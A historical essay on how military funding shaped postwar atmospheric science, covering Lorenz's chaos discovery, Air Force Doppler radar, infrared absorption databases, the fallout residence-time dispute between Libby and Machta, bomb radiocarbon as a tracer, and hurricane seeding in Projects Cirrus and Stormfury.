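For example, $\hat{y}$ could be tomorrow's pressure in Boston. The $x$ values would then be today's pressures at other stations, and the $b$ values would be the weights that best fitted past records. With hundreds of stations, there are too many weights to estimate reliably. In his first report from the project, in 1956, Lorenz showed how to replace the stations with a few patterns that together account for most of the variation in the maps. He called these patterns empirical orthogonal functions. In a review, Monahan calls the method fundamentally important for exploring atmospheric, oceanic and climate data.

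Some statisticians went further and argued that regression could do as well as numerical forecasting ever would, based partly on a theorem by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener. "I didn't believe it myself," Lorenz recalled in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Ed Reckoning*. To test the claim, he planned to have a computer generate artificial weather from a set of equations, then see whether regression could predict it. He needed equations whose results never repeated, because anyone can forecast a repeating series by looking up what happened last time.

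White helped Lorenz choose a computer, a $47,000 Royal McBee LGP-30, which Lorenz kept in his office. He settled on 12 equations for a simplified two-layer atmosphere with heating and friction. The artificial weather was irregular, and regression predicted it poorly, which answered his original question.

During this work Lorenz stopped the machine and restarted it from a row of numbers it had printed earlier. When he came back from coffee, the new run no longer matched the old one. The computer worked to six decimal places but printed three, so he had changed the starting values by less than one part in a thousand. After about two months of simulated weather, the difference had grown large enough to dominate the result. Emanuel dates this to 1961, but that must be too late, because Lorenz described the result at a symposium on numerical forecasting in Tokyo in 1960. Lewis and Lakshmivarahan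 place it in 1959.

Lorenz's paper in Tokyo was about regression only. His finding about small changes in initial conditions came up because the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin asked whether he had tried making them. Jule Charney then questioned whether a system with far more variables would behave the same way. Lorenz remembered the audience accepting his conclusion, but Akio Arakawa, who was also there, remembered most people sharing Charney's doubt and thought Lorenz's next model did more to persuade people.

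In 1961 Lorenz drove to Hartford to see Saltzman, who was modelling convection in a fluid heated from below with seven equations. One of his solutions refused to settle down. Four of its seven variables had faded to zero, which meant that three were enough to produce irregular behaviour:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \sigma(Y - X), \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = rX - Y - XZ, \qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = XY - bZ$$

$X$ is the speed at which the fluid turns over, $Y$ is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and $Z$ is how far the change of temperature with height departs from a straight line. The constant $r$ represents the strength of the heating, while $\sigma$ depends on the fluid and $b$ depends on the shape of the rolls. With $\sigma = 10$ and $b = 8/3$, steady convection becomes unstable once $r$ exceeds 24.74, and Lorenz used $r = 28$.

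*Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz 1963), the paper that followed, also contains a general argument that does not depend on these equations. It concerns systems that stay within bounds and keep returning close to earlier states. If such a system were stable, then each time it came close to an earlier state it would stay close to the path it took from there, and so would more or less repeat itself. A system of this kind that never repeats itself, as seems to be the case with weather, must therefore be unstable, and any error in observing its present state may grow until the forecast is worthless.

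In the 1960s, when international planners hoped for two-week forecasts, Charney persuaded the leading modellers to run pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting points. Small errors doubled in about five days, so halving the initial error would extend a useful forecast by only five days.

A footnote on the first page of Lorenz's 1963 paper, "Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow", describes the research as "sponsored by the Geophysics Research Directorate of the Air Force Cambridge Research Center". General Arnold had backed Irving Krick's long-range forecasts, but the Air Force had now paid for a strong argument against them. The directorate's parent laboratory also published a report by Lorenz on predictability that year. The Air Force was still funding him in 1982, when he wrote *Low-Order Models of Atmospheric Circulations* under contract to its geophysics laboratory.

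If Lorenz had not inherited a military-funded statistics project, he would probably have come to the question later or by another route. To that extent, the contract changed what he studied. But nobody chose the outcome, and the Air Force could not have ordered it. The National Academies ask whether the Air Force, or any agency other than the National Science Foundation's atmospheric division, would fund such work now.

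### Weather radar

GRD also did research with its own staff, and its radar group is the best example of what they could achieve. David Atlas, a wartime weather officer who had taken part in the Thunderstorm Project, became head of a new Weather Radar Branch in 1948. The Air Force wanted warning of storms that could damage aircraft and bases, and the group began with the basic question of what a radar echo reveals about the rain or snow that produced it.

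The laboratory also studied radar echoes from air that looked clear. Some researchers attributed them to birds and insects, others to turbulence, which mixes air of different temperature and humidity and so bends radio waves slightly. The dispute lasted more than a decade. By the late 1960s the laboratory had flown aircraft through the air its radars were observing and found that turbulence caused many of the echoes. Later radars that measure the wind overhead in clear weather rely on this result.

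Ordinary radar shows where the rain is but not how the air is moving. Doppler radar measures movement towards or away from the antenna. Suppose a radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres sends out a pulse every thousandth of a second, and raindrops approach it at 10 metres a second. Between pulses the drops come one centimetre closer, so the signal's round trip shortens by two centimetres, a fifth of a wavelength. The returning wave shifts by a fifth of a cycle, or 72 degrees. In general

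$$v = \frac{\lambda\,\Delta\phi}{4\pi T}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $T$ the time between pulses and $\Delta\phi$ the shift in radians. Bell Laboratories had devised the "pulse pair" method, which gets the speed from successive pulses in this way. In the 1960s and 1970s Atlas's former branch adapted it to give speeds at every distance along the beam while a storm was in progress, and added automatic analysis and colour displays.

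By the end of the 1960s one of its scientists, Ralph Donaldson, had shown that a single Doppler radar could detect rotation in a storm, a sign that a tornado might form. In a rotating storm, the radar detects air rushing towards it on one side of a small area and air rushing away on the other side, at the same distance from the radar.

These methods reached civilian forecasters partly because people changed jobs. Edwin Kessler left the branch to become the first director of the National Severe Storms Laboratory in Oklahoma in 1964. In the late 1970s the Air Force group joined a trial of Doppler radar there. The trial led the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Transportation to build a national network together. Its radars replaced 1950s-design sets that measured only the strength of the echo. Nine of the 19 programs that interpreted data on the first units came from the Air Force laboratory,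 including ones for tracking storms and for detecting hail and tornadoes. Civilian laboratories supplied most of the others.

The group's reputation as a pioneer comes largely from its own members and its laboratory's historian, but the number of programs can be checked independently. Some of its success probably came from long tenure. Glover and Metcalf (1990), in *A History of Weather Radar Research in the U.S. Air Force*, report that six of its first nine employees were still at the laboratory in 1980. A university group that had to renew its contract every year or two would have struggled to keep a team together for thirty years. The Air Force and the scientists had little to disagree about, since tornadoes threaten parked bombers as well as farmhouses.

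### Infrared light and carbon dioxide

Missiles, aircraft and tanks give off infrared radiation, and a sensor can find them by it if enough gets through the air. Each gas in the air absorbs infrared at thousands of narrow wavelengths, known as lines. The fraction that survives at any one wavelength is

$$\tau = e^{-(k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + \dots)}$$

where $u$ is the amount of each gas along the path and $k$ is how strongly it absorbs at that wavelength. If 10 kilometres of air let half the radiation through, 20 kilometres of the same air let through a quarter. The designer of a sensor has to know the lines well enough to choose a wavelength at which $k$ is small.

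The same numbers determine how much heat the Earth loses to space. At sea level, frequent collisions between molecules broaden the absorption lines until they overlap, and laboratory measurements under those conditions had persuaded many scientists that carbon dioxide already blocked all the infrared it could. Higher up, the lines are narrower and leave gaps, so additional carbon dioxide can absorb more infrared. Gilbert Plass, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, used a computer to calculate the radiation passing through each layer of the atmosphere. In 1956 he estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 3.6°C, though he held water vapour and clouds fixed, so the figure is less exact than it looks. Historians generally credit ONR with supporting him, and Johns Hopkins also had a GRD contract. Neither service had much reason to study the climate, but Plass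 did so using knowledge that the military wanted for other purposes.

In the 1950s the Air Force's GRD began basic research on how molecules absorb light, and in the 1960s it gave universities a large programme of infrared contracts. Its laboratory collected the results in a database, now called HITRAN, which lists the position and strength of each absorption line. In 1978 the Defense Department adopted HITRAN as a standard, along with two programs that calculate how much infrared passes through the air. One of them, LOWTRAN, became so widely used by civilian scientists and engineers that Liebowitz calls it "ubiquitous". She adds that similar programs for the upper atmosphere are useful for modelling ozone loss and climate change.

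Military demand probably affected the field more here than in Starr's project. Measuring thousands of lines one by one is slow and expensive, and it is doubtful that any patron of the time would have paid for so much of it without the sensors. Military demand affected which measurements existed, and researchers outside the military were free to use them.

### Missiles, blasts and ice

Other research followed the needs of particular weapons much more closely. GRD's largest subject was the upper air through which missiles would fly. It defined this region by the equipment available to study it, from about 100,000 feet, the limit for balloons, to about 100 miles, the limit for captured German V-2 rockets. Because the Sun controls conditions at those heights, the Air Force built a solar observatory in New Mexico with Harvard astronomers and opened it in 1952. Astronomers continued to use the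 site long after the early missiles were gone.

Some military projects began with ideas from academic scientists. In 1946 Maurice Ewing, a geophysicist at Columbia, suggested that sound might travel very long distances through certain layers of the atmosphere, as it does in the deep sea. Through Project Mogul, the Air Force hoped to detect Soviet missiles and atomic tests with microphones hung from balloons. The project failed, but New York University had developed large polyethylene balloons for it to replace clusters of rubber ones, and the Navy adopted the design for its own high-altitude research.

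Later in the 1950s, missiles launched from Florida became unstable or went off course where the wind changed sharply just above and below the jet stream. Norman Sissenwine of GRD worked out a detailed profile of wind against height so that engineers could design missiles for these winds. The laboratory also sent aircraft and rockets to measure the upper air after high-altitude nuclear explosions, because officers wanted to know whether radio and radar would still work in a nuclear war. To understand the effects of a blast, scientists also had to know the region's normal state. In the 1960s Rocco Narcisi used rockets to take measurements between roughly 40 and 70 miles up and found metals from burnt-up meteors and charged clusters of water molecules in a layer scientists had thought was chemically simple.

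Geography mattered most in the Arctic, where GRD studied both the ice islands and polar radio blackouts. In 1954 A. P. Crary and I. Browne wrote a report for the Air Force on the probable locations of ice islands in the Arctic basin that January. The report was of little use for studying the general circulation, but a pilot looking for somewhere to land might have needed it badly.

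## Nuclear fallout and bomb radiocarbon as tracers

The Air Force also needed to detect Soviet atomic tests. A nuclear explosion produces radioactive particles that can drift for thousands of miles before they come down as fallout. Aircraft can collect these particles on paper filters, and meteorologists can use recent winds to estimate where they came from. In 1948 Harry Wexler, who headed research at the Weather Bureau, set up a Special Projects Section to do this for the Air Force. He chose Lester Machta, who had just earned a doctorate at MIT, to run it. Machta had taught in the wartime weather schools at Chanute Field and Grand Rapids, according to his Physics Today obituary, *Lester Machta*.

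The section practised on American tests in the Pacific that year, comparing the winds with air samples collected by drones. In September 1949 a filter on an Air Force weather plane picked up debris from the first Soviet bomb, and Machta's group helped trace the air back to its source. In *Radiation Ecologies*, a history of the fallout problem, Jessee (2013) argues that when the section later tracked clouds from American tests across the United States, it was still mainly trying to improve the detection of Soviet tests.

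### Rain over Rochester

The AEC needed meteorologists to help choose where and when to test. In August 1950 a group that included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller met at Los Alamos to judge whether southern Nevada was safe. Two meteorologists said they could pick a day with no rain near the site for ten hours after a shot, and be right 99.9 percent of the time. The group concluded that only places within 150 miles were a concern. Fermi thought the projections were uncertain and refused to sign the report.

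Testing in Nevada began in January 1951. Within a week Eastman Kodak, more than 2,000 miles away in Rochester, New York, found radioactivity in its air filters after a thunderstorm. The levels were too low to raise health concerns, but radioactive dust spoils film. Merril Eisenbud of the AEC's Health and Safety Laboratory then learned that the AEC did not monitor fallout more than 200 miles from the site. He built a network, mostly at Weather Bureau stations, that collected dust on square-foot sheets of sticky film. It had 45 stations after the first tests and 120 by 1953. Jessee concludes that the AEC agreed to the network chiefly because film manufacturers might sue. Staff sent in the films once a month, too late to protect anyone on a day of heavy fallout.

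Rain can bring a cloud's particles down in one place, but the AEC assumed in its safety case that the atmosphere would dilute whatever left the site. Machta later reported that after most Nevada tests, about ten times as much radioactivity reached the ground on wet days as on dry ones. In 1953 a storm dropped Nevada debris on Troy, New York, where a scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute noticed it before the AEC did. Robert List, Machta's colleague, calculated that without the station at nearby Albany, the network's estimate of fallout in the area would have been about a thousand times too low.

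### Libby's reservoir

Clouds from the Nevada tests rarely left the troposphere, where rain clears out fine particles in about a month. The hydrogen bomb, which the AEC first tested in late 1952, threw debris into the stratosphere, the stable layer above, where no rain falls. Nobody knew how long the debris would stay there.

The AEC already had a secret study of the long-range effects of nuclear weapons, Project Gabriel, and in the summer of 1953 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, held a conference to review it. RAND classified its conference report (RAND 1953) and later published a version with some deletions. RAND reported Gabriel's conclusion that strontium-90 was the most dangerous product of a bomb. The body treats strontium much like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and settles in bone. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 28 years.

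The conference led to Project Sunshine, a worldwide survey of strontium-90 in soil, water, food and human bones. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Bethe on SUNSHINE and Fallout (1954)*, calls its name the most deliberately misleading of any government programme. According to RAND, the AEC gave the University of Chicago the contract for the pilot survey. Willard Libby, the Chicago chemist who had invented radiocarbon dating, took a leading part in the summer study and became an AEC commissioner in 1954. The project stayed secret until January 1956, when Libby described it in a speech.

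Libby proposed that the stratosphere works like a reservoir with a slow leak. In 1953 the best evidence was dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, which had coloured sunsets around the world for years. By 1956 he had estimated how much strontium-90 the bombs had put into the stratosphere and compared it with how much reached the ground each year. About 10 percent came down annually, so a particle stayed up for an average of 10 years, give or take 5. He also assumed that the debris mixed evenly through the stratosphere and came down almost evenly over the globe.

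### What the residence time changes

Libby's reservoir is a one-box model. If $S$ is the amount in the stratosphere and $\tau$ the residence time, the average time a particle stays there, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{S}{\tau}, \qquad S(t) = S_0\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

If fallout has a residence time of $\tau$ years, the share that comes down in the first year is $1 - e^{-1/\tau}$. This is about 10 percent for a residence time of 10 years and 39 percent for 2 years. After five years, the total shares are 39 percent and 92 percent, respectively.

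Libby also argued that long storage would let strontium-90 decay significantly before anyone could eat it, as Jessee (2012), in *Stratospheric Controversy*, summarises the dispute. The model lets one check this. Strontium-90 loses about 2.5 percent of its atoms a year, so $\lambda = 0.025$, and the share that decays while still in the stratosphere is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + 1/\tau}$$

Even with Libby's residence time of 10 years, only 20 percent of the strontium would decay before reaching the ground. With a residence time of 2 years, 5 percent would. Long storage mostly spread the same fallout over more years, which kept each year's dose low after a single series of tests. If countries kept testing at a steady rate, this benefit would fade, because each year's fallout would include debris from earlier tests.

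The assumption that fallout landed evenly mattered at least as much. If the true residence time were 2 years and the northern hemisphere's farm belt received twice the world average, the belt would get about eight times as much strontium-90 in the first year as Libby's model predicted.

### Machta's objections

Two British scientists had already described the stratosphere quite differently from Libby. Alan Brewer inferred from measurements of water vapour, and Gordon Dobson from measurements of ozone, that air rises into the stratosphere over the tropics, drifts slowly towards the poles and sinks in the middle and high latitudes. There it can return to the troposphere, most readily in spring, through breaks in the tropopause, the boundary between the two layers. If they were right, strontium-90 from bombs in the tropical Pacific would come down mainly in the temperate latitudes, where most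 of the world's people and farms are.

In 1956 the National Academy of Sciences set up committees to report on the effects of radiation. Wexler chaired the one on meteorology, and Machta drafted its report. His May draft estimated that debris stayed in the stratosphere for roughly five years, with an upper limit of ten because nobody knew how it left. Libby had met the committee and objected. On 21 May the academy's president and the committee chairmen decided not to "go into great detail" about fallout, and the published report omitted the criticism. A week after publication Machta wrote to the president that the committee had "serious reservations" about some of Libby's measurements and interpretations.

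Machta took the argument to the Washington Academy of Sciences in November. In *Meteorological Factors Affecting Spread of Radioactivity from Nuclear Bombs* (Machta, 1956), he questioned how Libby had measured the fallout on the ground. Libby had assumed that the sticky film caught 70 percent of the strontium-90. Machta thought 40 percent more likely, which would raise any estimate based on film alone by three-quarters. Libby had also not accounted for particles that stuck to walls and leaves, or for fallout that rain washed out of the soil samples. In New York City, much of the fallout of 1955 had arrived in three or four months rather than evenly through the year.

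Machta couldn't challenge the other half of the calculation, the amount in the stratosphere, because doing so might have revealed classified data. He had sent the talk to the AEC for security review and offered to include any comments from Libby. He also told his audience that the only alternative to Libby's analysis was to argue for changes in details.

Machta was bolder before Congress in 1957, when the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on fallout. He described the Brewer–Dobson circulation and showed that ground stations had found two to three times as much fallout in the northern temperate latitudes as near the equator. Libby replied that the excess came from the Nevada tests, a reasonable objection because their debris did come down in that belt. Machta answered that the debris was too old and too plentiful to have come from there. When Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico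 pressed Libby on whether uneven fallout would change how much testing was safe, Libby conceded, "You are certainly right, Senator."

In 1958 Machta and List used data from one of Libby's own talks to argue, in *Meteorological Interpretation of Sr90 Fallout*, that the fallout was uneven. Norman Stewart's group in England was also applying the Brewer–Dobson model to fallout. E. A. Martell, of the Air Force's Cambridge laboratories, thought Libby was roughly right about the American tests in the Pacific. He attributed the excess fallout in the north to Soviet tests, whose debris he thought entered the lower polar stratosphere and left it within months.

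### Balloons, spy planes and tungsten

In 1953 the AEC tried to sample the stratosphere directly with a balloon-borne device that caught particles by electric charge. The device worked badly in thin air, and the AEC gave up the next year. From 1956 General Mills, a food company that also made balloons, flew a better sampler from Minnesota, and later from Texas, Panama and Brazil.

Machta and List (1959), in *Analysis of Stratospheric Strontium-90 Measurements*, calculated from balloon data that the stratosphere had held the debris of about 7.8 megatons of fission in early 1957, while estimates from the list of tests gave 20 to 24. They thought the filters might catch only 30 percent of the particles at 50,000 feet and 82 percent at 90,000, and their global figure rested on one flight a month at each of 16 points. Taken at face value, the low figure meant that debris came down faster than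 anyone had supposed, but neither side had to change its mind because the data were so weak.

In 1957 the Defense Department's weapons-effects organisation, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, began using a better method, flying U-2 spy planes with paper filters through the stratosphere from New York State and Puerto Rico. It kept the flights secret from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), on the grounds that it would have no control over security there. It told the AEC about the flights in mid-1958 but withheld the results until Christmas Eve.

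The flights gave a "residence half-life" of about two years. In the one-box model, the mean residence time is the half-life divided by 0.693, or 2.9 years, and about 29 percent of the debris leaves each year. General Herbert Loper, who reported the results to the congressional committee in February 1959, gave the yearly fraction as three-tenths. Libby wrote back that he now thought four years likely, and that it would be "difficult to push it down to the 2 years you give". If his four years was a mean, as his earlier figure had been, the two estimates differed by only about one year.

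On 13 March, in a speech in Seattle, Libby nevertheless told the public that the debris stayed up for 5 to 10 years. Anderson, furious, asked the Defense Department to declassify Loper's letter, but it refused on Libby's advice because the data were preliminary. After Anderson accused it of gagging Congress, the department relented, and he published the correspondence on 22 March.

The hearings that followed in May also covered a tracer that answered Libby's objection about Nevada. In 1958 the AEC had arranged for some of its Pacific bombs to release tungsten-185, which no other tests had produced. Any tungsten-185 in the middle latitudes must therefore have come from the tropics. Frank Shelton, the technical director of the weapons project, testified that the flights had shown it spreading mainly through the northern hemisphere. He put the residence time at about two years for debris from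 tropical tests and one year for debris from Soviet tests in the north. He expected the strontium-90 on the ground to more than double by 1960, even without more tests.

By 1960 the National Academy of Sciences had stopped using a single residence time for fallout in the stratosphere, since the time depends on the latitude, height and season of the explosion. Later measurements continued to give short residence times. Feely, Seitz and colleagues, chemists at the company Isotopes, reported in a November 1965 manuscript that in the two years after the last large tests, half the particles left the stratosphere in about 10 months. Hirose and Povinec (2015), in *Sources of plutonium in the atmosphere and stratosphere-troposphere mixing*, found a residence time for plutonium of 1.5 years, plus or minus half a year.

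| Estimate | Mean residence time (years) | Share leaving in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Libby, 1956 | 10 | 10% |
| Machta's draft for the academy, 1956 | 5 | 18% |
| Libby's letter to Loper, 1959 | 4 | 22% |
| First results of the U-2 flights, 1958 | 2.9 | 29% |
| Shelton, tropical tests, 1959 | 2 | 39% |
| Hirose and Povinec, plutonium | 1.5 | 49% |
| Feely and colleagues, particles, 1965 | 1.2 | 57% |
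| Shelton, Soviet tests, 1959 | 1 | 63% |

Fallout in the northern hemisphere peaks in spring, with its highest levels in April and May and its lowest in November, according to *Cancer Incidence of Finnish Sami*. Fallout also landed mainly in the north. In 1963, after the United States and the Soviet Union had resumed testing on a huge scale, 97 petabecquerels of strontium-90 came down in the northern hemisphere and 12 in the southern, according to *Applications of PERALS-Alpha Spectrometry for the Investigation of Radionuclides in Water Samples*. (A petabecquerel is a million billion atomic decays a second.) Soviet bombs exploded much further north than the American ones of the 1950s, so the eight-to-one ratio in 1963 is not a clean test of the Brewer–Dobson model.

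### Milk, and what the AEC told people

The AEC usually described fallout by national or world averages. In the summer of 1957, heavy fallout from Nevada fell on the upper Midwest, and Sunshine researchers found 23 units of strontium-90 in milk at Mandan, North Dakota, where the permissible limit was 100. The AEC told nobody in the state. Residents found out the next spring, after a Sunshine scientist collecting bone samples accidentally told reporters.

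Averages also hid short-lived iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. In 1960 AEC analyst Harold Knapp estimated that children in Jefferson City, Missouri, who drank a litre of milk a day had received a thyroid dose of 2.5 rads over two years. External measurements for the same period showed a few hundredths of a rad. Knapp did the calculation because Anderson had asked the AEC for a report.

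The AEC had a legal duty to develop nuclear weapons and was also the main body telling Americans whether the tests were safe. A long residence time and evenly spread fallout suited its weapons work. Jessee thinks that Libby's politics coloured his judgement but that he was genuinely committed to studying the problem, and the record supports both claims. The AEC paid for much of the evidence against him, including the tungsten tracer. Its Division of Biology and Medicine sponsored the 1959 paper in which Machta and List wrote that every estimate of a single residence time, including Machta's own estimate of five years, conflicted with known meteorology.

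The AEC's interest is much more evident in what reached the public, and when. Libby's estimate that fallout stayed in the stratosphere for ten years was the official figure from 1956, and the academy's committee, which was supposed to be independent, published nothing against it. It isn't clear whether Libby asked for the cut, but he had lobbied hard. His Seattle speech counts more heavily against him, because he had already written privately that he believed a lower figure. Secrecy rules also kept some disagreement from the public without anyone needing to suppress a result, since Machta could not openly dispute a number he was not allowed to discuss.

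The AEC's priorities also left gaps in the measurements. Its first network could not warn anyone, and it was slow to study iodine in milk. The Defense Department, which had less at stake in Libby's figure, produced the data that refuted it but withheld them until Congress forced their release. Machta said in a 1993 interview that he thought he had been "misled" into underestimating the possible damage from American tests. Still, the AEC did not have to push meteorologists into this research. Machta had closed his 1956 talk by pointing out that they too would learn from work on the strontium-90 problem.

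### Carbon-14 after the test ban

Nuclear explosions also release neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. Cosmic rays make the same isotope naturally, and Libby had based radiocarbon dating on it. Carbon-14 combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, so it goes wherever carbon dioxide goes. Because it is a gas, it does not settle out the way particles do. Feely and colleagues found that half of it left the stratosphere in about 18 months, compared with 10 months for particles.

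In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere peaked in 1963 and 1964 at nearly double its natural level. The southern hemisphere reached a lower peak about a year later, because air takes about a year to mix across the equator. The excess had halved by the early 1970s, and about a tenth remained by 2000. The ocean and plants took up carbon-14, and carbon dioxide from coal and oil, which contain none, diluted what was left in the air. Very little was lost to radioactive decay, since carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years.

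The treaty therefore gave scientists a pulse of labelled carbon dioxide with a fairly sharp end. To find how fast the gas enters the sea, they measure how much bomb carbon-14 has collected beneath each square metre of surface:

$$N = k R \int (A_{\text{air}} - A_{\text{sea}})\,dt$$

Here $N$ is the number of extra atoms, $k$ is the carbon dioxide entering each square metre in a year, and $R$ is the natural number of carbon-14 atoms in a mole of carbon, about $7 \times 10^{11}$. The two $A$ terms are the excess in the air and in the surface water, as fractions of the natural level. Suppose a survey finds $8 \times 10^{13}$ extra atoms, and the air's excess has been 0.5 above the water's for 12 years. Then

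$$k = \frac{8 \times 10^{13}}{7 \times 10^{11} \times 0.5 \times 12} \approx 19 \ \text{moles per square metre per year}$$

The ocean takes up about 80 billion tonnes of carbon a year from the air and returns nearly all of it. These round numbers are close to the estimates made in the 1970s. Later researchers have argued for a somewhat lower rate, because the estimate depends on how well a limited number of ship stations represents the whole ocean.

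The Geochemical Ocean Sections Study, or GEOSECS, made this tracer work possible. It sampled the Atlantic in 1972 and 1973, the Pacific in 1973 and 1974, and the Indian Ocean in 1977 and 1978. Ships lowered bottles to every depth along lines thousands of miles long. The NSF provided most of the money. One of the study's leaders, Harmon Craig of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, had proposed in 1956 that the National Academy of Sciences sponsor nuclear explosions purely for oceanography. He wanted his colleagues to see the bomb "primarily as an experiment of the earth". The academy's report left the idea out.

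GEOSECS also measured tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen with a half-life of about 12 years, which hydrogen bombs release in large amounts. Tritium becomes part of water and falls as rain, so it can be used to trace the water itself. In 1963 rain in the northern middle latitudes contained hundreds of times the natural amount. By 1972 tritium had reached the sea floor in the far North Atlantic, which showed that surface water had sunk thousands of metres there within about ten years. A survey in 1981 found it further south.

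### Bomb carbon in plants

Plants took up bomb carbon-14 as well, and scientists still use it to study them. Graven, Warren and colleagues (2024) drew up a new budget of the carbon-14 from the 1960s tests in *Bomb radiocarbon evidence for strong global carbon uptake and turnover*. Such a budget starts with the total that the bombs made and subtracts what stayed in the air and what entered the ocean, and the rest must be on land. The calculation depends on knowing how much was still in the stratosphere, which the sampling flights of the 1960s help to show. One programme, Project Stardust, took filter and gas samples between 1961 and 1967, according to its final report by Isotopes.

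Graven and colleagues compared the radiocarbon budget with the vegetation models that climate scientists use, and found that most of the models put too little carbon-14 into plants. The comparison implies that net primary productivity, the carbon that plants take in minus what they breathe out, is probably at least 80 billion tonnes a year, while current models give between 43 and 76 billion.

If plants take in more carbon than the models predict but hold no more of it, they must also lose it sooner. The world's vegetation contains roughly 450 billion tonnes of carbon. If plants take in 80 billion tonnes a year, a carbon atom stays for about 5.6 years on average, and if they take in 43 billion, it stays for more than 10. Cain and Graven (2024), in *Unlocking the secrets of carbon turnover*, point out that many climate plans rely on natural carbon removal, such as planting forests, and some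 of the carbon those forests absorb could return to the air earlier than the plans assume.

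## Seeding hurricanes, from Project Cirrus to Project Stormfury

Von Neumann had hoped that computers would one day help people control the weather. In 1946 scientists at General Electric (GE) thought they had found a quicker way, and the armed services paid them to try it. Their work led to a joint Navy and Weather Bureau programme to seed hurricanes. For some years, the programme seemed to have weakened one.

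### How seeding works

Water droplets in a cloud often stay liquid well below 0°C, and meteorologists call such droplets supercooled. Ice needs something to start growing on, usually a speck of the right kind of dust, called an ice nucleus, and these specks are scarce. Without one, a small droplet can stay liquid down to about −40°C.

Cloud seeding makes supercooled water droplets freeze. Dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) is so cold, about −78°C, that ice crystals form around a falling pellet without a nucleus to grow on. Silver iodide crystals closely resemble those of ice, so ice grows on them once the air is colder than about −5°C.

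Water evaporates more readily from a droplet than from ice at the same temperature, so vapour leaves the droplets and settles on the new crystals, which can grow heavy enough to fall as snow or rain. Freezing also releases heat. A gram of water gives off about 334 joules as it freezes, and warming a kilogram of air by 1°C takes about 1,005 joules. If each kilogram of air in a cloud holds one gram of supercooled water, freezing all of it warms the air by

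$$\Delta T = \frac{334}{1005} \approx 0.33\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

A cloud rises because it is slightly warmer than the air around it, so even a third of a degree of extra warmth can make it grow taller. The people who seeded hurricanes wanted the heat released when cloud water freezes, whereas rainmakers mostly want the falling ice crystals.

### Project Cirrus and the Savannah hurricane

Vincent Schaefer discovered at GE's laboratory in 1946 that dry ice could seed clouds, and his colleague Bernard Vonnegut soon found that silver iodide worked too. That November, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, Schaefer dropped dry ice into a cloud from an aeroplane and started a snowfall at Pittsfield, Massachusetts. The scientists took the idea to the military. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Schaefer's superior, the Nobel-winning chemist Irving Langmuir, persuaded GE, the Army Signal Corps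 and the Office of Naval Research to join in what became Project Cirrus. NOAA's *70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment* names the Naval Research Laboratory as the Navy's participant instead.

On 13 October 1947 three Air Force bombers flew to a hurricane that had crossed Florida. It seemed a safe choice because it was 415 miles east of Jacksonville and heading out to sea. The crew of one aircraft crushed dry ice and scattered 80 pounds of it along 100 miles of the outer clouds, then dropped two 50-pound loads into one tall cloud. The aircraft stayed out of the storm's centre because they had no equipment for finding the eye. The crews saw the cloud layer below them break up after the first run, while the tall cloud kept growing.

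The next day they found the hurricane nearly 100 miles west of where they expected it. It had turned 135 degrees to the left and was getting stronger. On 15 October it struck Savannah, Georgia, where it killed one person, and it did about $2 million of damage in Georgia and South Carolina. People threatened to sue. Langmuir said he was "99% sure" that the seeding had turned the storm, which probably weakened GE's legal position.

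Reichelderfer, the Weather Bureau's chief, disagreed and had three of his meteorologists look for an unseeded hurricane that had taken a similar path. They found one, which The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, identifies as a storm of 1906. According to the site, the 1947 hurricane had also begun to turn before the aircraft reached it. The site is a weak source, but if it is right about this, the seeding cannot have started the turn. The earlier storm is weaker evidence because it showed only that hurricanes can turn like this on their own. That meant Langmuir could not treat the turn itself as proof, but it left open what had turned the 1947 hurricane.

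Langmuir was not discouraged. In 1948 he told readers of Fortune that within a year or two people would probably be able to "abolish most damage effects from hurricanes". From late 1949 he had silver iodide released in New Mexico on a weekly schedule, and claimed to see a weekly rhythm in rainfall as far away as the Ohio valley. Weather Bureau statisticians replied that records from before anyone seeded clouds contained similar weekly rhythms. Their objection, the same as in 1947, was that weather varies so much by itself that a striking event after seeding means little unless one knows how often such events happen anyway.

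According to NOAA, scientists avoided mentioning hurricanes and weather modification together for years after the Savannah hurricane. When government researchers tested seeding equipment in a hurricane in 1958, they kept the test quiet until they were sure the storm would not change course.

### The plan for Stormfury

In 1961 Robert Simpson, a Weather Bureau hurricane researcher, proposed seeding the eyewall, the ring of tall clouds around the calm eye where a hurricane's winds are strongest. Pierre St. Amand's group at the Navy's weapons centre in China Lake, California, had already developed flares that released silver iodide as they burned and fell. The Bureau and the Navy tried them on Hurricane Esther that September, and on 30 July 1962 the Navy and the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent, signed an agreement that set up Project Stormfury. According to *Project Stormfury* (U.S.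 Naval Weather Service Command and NOAA, 1970), the project's annual report for 1969, the National Science Foundation added some support and the Air Force lent aircraft. The directors were civilians, with a naval officer as assistant.

The Navy therefore influenced the project's method more than its research question. Its flares let a single jet put huge numbers of ice nuclei into a cloud within minutes, which the Weather Bureau could not have done alone. The military also secretly used silver iodide flares to make rain over Laos.

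Simpson reasoned that freezing the supercooled water in the eyewall would warm the air there. Warmer air is less dense, so surface pressure would fall slightly beneath the eyewall, where the pressure gradient was steepest. If the pressure in the eye stayed the same, the gradient would weaken, and so would the winds it drove.

Computer experiments by Stanley Rosenthal, of the hurricane laboratory in Miami, gave evidence against this idea, and the project changed its hypothesis. The new hypothesis was that seeding would make the clouds just outside the eyewall grow taller. These clouds would draw in some of the moist air flowing towards the centre and deprive the old eyewall of that air, and a new, wider eyewall would form around it.

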